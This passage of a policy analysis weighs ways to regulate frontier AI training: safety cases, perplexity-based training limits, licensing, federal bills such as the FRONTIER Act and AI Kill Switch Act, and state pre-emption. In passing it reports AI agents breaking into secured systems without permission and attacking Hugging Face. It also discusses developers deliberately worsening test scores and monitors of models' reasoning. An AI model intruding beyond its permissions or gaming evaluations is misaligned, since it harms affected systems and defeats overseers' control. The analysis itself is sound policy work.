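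The burden on the developer depends on when the law requires the safety case. American drug regulators have 30 days to respond before a trial. If the AI regulator had the same period and the example developer filed on 31 May, the day it finished its tests, its staff would start using the model on 30 June instead of 1 June. The developer could avoid the delay by filing on 2 May, but it would then have to leave out any tests it ran after that date.

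If a safety case had been required before pre-training, the developer would have had to file it by 2 December, before the model existed. The developer couldn't have shown what the model would be able to do, but it could have shown how it would protect the weights and which sandboxes and monitors it would use. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI policy, suggests a narrower requirement. He thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government can steal model weights from American companies, and says Congress could make companies prevent this before they train more powerful models. Outside experts could test this security today by trying to break in.

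A safety case about a model's behaviour is much harder to judge. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI policy, argued in a comment on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue. If he is right, a strict regulator would have to reject every safety case for the most capable models, while a lenient one would approve safety cases with weak evidence. Supporters can fairly reply that a developer without good evidence of safety should wait, but the rule might then work as a ban.

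### Common limits on training

Competing developers could agree on a limit that none of them will pass until safety research catches up. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this on 22 November 2026 and suggested using perplexity to help set the limit.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. To calculate log-perplexity, researchers take the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the natural logarithm, and average the results with the sign reversed:

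log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*, a Japanese news report, gives the example of a model that has narrowed the next token down to ten equally likely candidates, which has a perplexity of 10. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and therefore a log-perplexity of 0.

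OpenAI measures its models on a fixed set of the company's own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Assuming it uses natural logarithms, its figures convert as follows:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
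| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Powerful hacking and mathematical abilities |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The drops look small, but Pachocki expects the next one, to between 0.68 and 0.70, to bring further "transformative capabilities". He says OpenAI doesn't know what these capabilities will be and may not be testing for them. The Free Press Journal reported that he also expects AI to help produce a wave of improvements in pre-training, possibly as soon as 2027.

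He therefore wants developers to agree on how to test such a model, and how to look for holes in its safety case, before anyone first uses it. He also wants them to set a common limit and stay within it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he set no initial limit or date.

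Perplexity is practical for overseeing training because a developer can measure it throughout pre-training, long before the model is ready for most tests of its abilities. It also reflects improvements in method, which a limit on computation does not account for. Mowshowitz reported that Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for limits on training.

### Is perplexity a good enough measure?

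Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable because each company uses its own tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token.

Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the negative log probabilities add up to 1,040 for each. One tokeniser divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, giving a score of 1,040 / 1,300 = 0.80. The other divides it into 1,560, giving 1,040 / 1,560 = 0.67. The second model seems to have passed the 0.68 to 0.70 window, although it is no better than the first.

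Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens is a straightforward solution to this problem. OpenAI employees told Davidmanheim that an adjustment wouldn't be hard and that the company hadn't made a specific proposal yet. According to HeadTopics, Microsoft has tested one of its base models on OpenAI's data and reported a score of 0.819, so companies can at least share a test.

Developers might cheat on a shared test, since one close to the limit would want its model to score worse. Stein-Perlman thinks a developer could easily raise its model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about, for example by making the model slightly worse at the kind of code in the test. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be trivial but thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives. A regulator could make cheating harder by choosing the test material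 itself and keeping it secret.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also shows mathematically that a lower score doesn't guarantee a more accurate model. Suppose two models answer ten questions, each with two possible answers. The first gives the correct answer a probability of 60% every time, so it gets all ten right, and its log-perplexity is 0.51. The second gives the correct answer 95% on nine questions and 40% on the tenth. It gets one wrong but has a lower log-perplexity, 0.14, because its higher probabilities on the other nine outweigh the error.

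Mowshowitz raised the most important objection, that perplexity misses gains from post-training. Pachocki concedes this in the list of weaknesses that Mint's *Explained* reproduces. When a model learns to reason step by step, its abilities improve drastically but its perplexity doesn't fall. A company that reached the limit on 31 March could spend the next year on reinforcement learning without breaking the agreement. OpenAI's 2026 incidents mostly happened in that kind of training or in later tests, so a limit on perplexity alone wouldn't have prevented them. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with "other measurements", and whether the agreement would cover gains from post-training depends largely on what those are.

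Stein-Perlman would rather cap how much computation companies use. He argues that if companies only hold back their most capable models, researchers will keep finding better methods, and anyone who steals those methods could overtake everyone who kept to the limit.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would police themselves. Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, the legislators who wrote their states' frontier AI laws, had already suggested adding outside checks. On 4 September, they called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), the companies would negotiate it together and independent third parties would verify it. The legislators said that it wouldn't replace government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

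Competitors who agree to slow down may also be sued under antitrust law, which restricts deals between rivals. Some executives want an exemption, but Senator Josh Hawley rejected the idea in September, saying "No to them colluding any further", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He would make companies liable for agents they design recklessly. Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself.

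### Licensing

A licensing system would require developers to get permission before each large training run. It would close the most gaps, because the regulator would learn of the run in advance, could demand evidence and could refuse permission. None of the main federal bills would create a permanent licensing system.

The proposals that come closest to extending oversight to training are temporary bans. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up an agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and the ability to get into secured systems without permission. OpenAI's agents got into secured systems without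 permission in July, so the ban could cover existing models if meeting one criterion is enough. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would ban models that can improve themselves until a set of federal safeguards is in place.

Licensing could entrench the companies that already lead. Darren Kimura, a chief executive who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez, made a similar point about OpenAI's request to California, arguing that smaller competitors may struggle to afford the same safeguards. A long wait for a license would hurt a young company more than the cost of applying, because it has to keep paying its staff before it has anything to sell. If each of the 60,000 chips in the example run costs $2 an hour, 90 days of pre-training costs about $259 million. A $20 million application would add about 8%, which a company that can afford the run could probably pay. A fixed deadline for the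 regulator's decision and a high threshold that leaves small developers out would both help.

Companies could also train their models in a country without a licensing system, and foreign rivals could continue regardless. The US could still require a licence from any company that sells to Americans or has staff in the country, and few developers would give up that market. But it couldn't enforce this on a Chinese developer with no American business. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo plans a bill that would let American AI companies and universities work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety tests and ways to verify them. Without some agreement of that kind, a strict national licence would put domestic companies at a disadvantage.

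### Which federal proposals reach training?

| Proposal | Does it reach training? | Who could stop the work? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal evaluation bill | Partly: officials could demand code, training data and weights | The government could keep a model off the market, but not end a training run | Not passed |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, through safety frameworks, incident reports and audits | Nobody, although courts could order compliance | Split into separate bills |
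| FRONTIER Act | Yes, in the same ways and through emergency orders | The commerce secretary | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Unclear | The Department of Homeland Security | Not passed; its sponsor plans to pursue it in the new Congress |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Partly, through tests and incident reports | A federal judge, but only for release or use | A private draft |

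The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would give officials the most detailed evidence of any proposal in the table, but only about models they already knew existed.

Only the FRONTIER Act clearly lets an official stop training. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90, renewable after a new finding. The company could demand a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The company could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

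If the secretary stopped the example run on 30 January, the provisional order could last until 16 March. At $2 per chip an hour, 45 days of idle chips would cost the developer about $130 million. That cost is a strong reason to require a high standard of proof, but the bill's standard may be too high for models in training. It requires a present or impending catastrophic risk, defined by the same casualty and damage thresholds as in the state laws. The agents that attacked Hugging Face caused far less harm than that, so officials would have had to predict that a later incident could reach those thresholds. The secretary would also need to hear of the danger in time. A licensed auditor would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, but only the very largest developers would have such an auditor.

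The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep a working way to shut down their most advanced systems. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. The example run would meet the spending threshold, but a model brings in no revenue during training, so the developer might argue that the law doesn't apply yet. A kill switch also works only on computers the company controls, so it can't stop a stolen copy.

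Anthropic's draft would set a harm threshold similar to the FRONTIER Act's but give the government less power. To halt a model, the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Baker Botts describes the department's power as one to block release or use. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, which is a reasonable aim after the government cut off access to Anthropic's models in June. But the draft would give nobody the power to stop a dangerous training run.

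### What would happen to state laws?

Several of these proposals would also override (pre-empt) state law. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reported that the draft Great American AI Act included a three-year bar on state regulation of AI development. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, expected the bar to affect SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law most.

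Supporters of pre-emption argue that AI companies need one national standard instead of 50. This is a good argument if the federal standard is at least as strict as the state laws it replaces. The FRONTIER Act is stricter than California's law in requiring faster reporting, setting minimum requirements for frameworks and including a power to stop work. But its frameworks wouldn't be due until a year after it became law. If pre-emption started immediately, companies could spend that year with weaker duties than they have now.

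The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding new duties on transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk, so California probably could not adopt Newsom's recommendation of independent testing during training. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called limits on state lawmakers "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk. States have regulated technology while Congress stalled, and they passed all three frontier AI laws.

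Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, reported that Trahan is reworking the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

### Prospects after the elections

The November elections made federal legislation more likely, but Democrats would still need Republican votes to pass it. They will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. Trump has suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. To override one, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives.

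Like the whistleblower bill, the current bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they pass before then. Wiblin sees signs that incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches could win enough votes to override a veto, but he doubts that rules strict enough to slow development could. Near-miss reporting therefore has a better chance of passing than licensing, and it would produce the evidence lawmakers need to decide whether the benefits of licensing outweigh its drawbacks.

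Congressional committees can act without the president by questioning company executives under oath. Wiblin suggests asking which models OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are training and how much computation they are using. No American law requires the companies to tell the government either.
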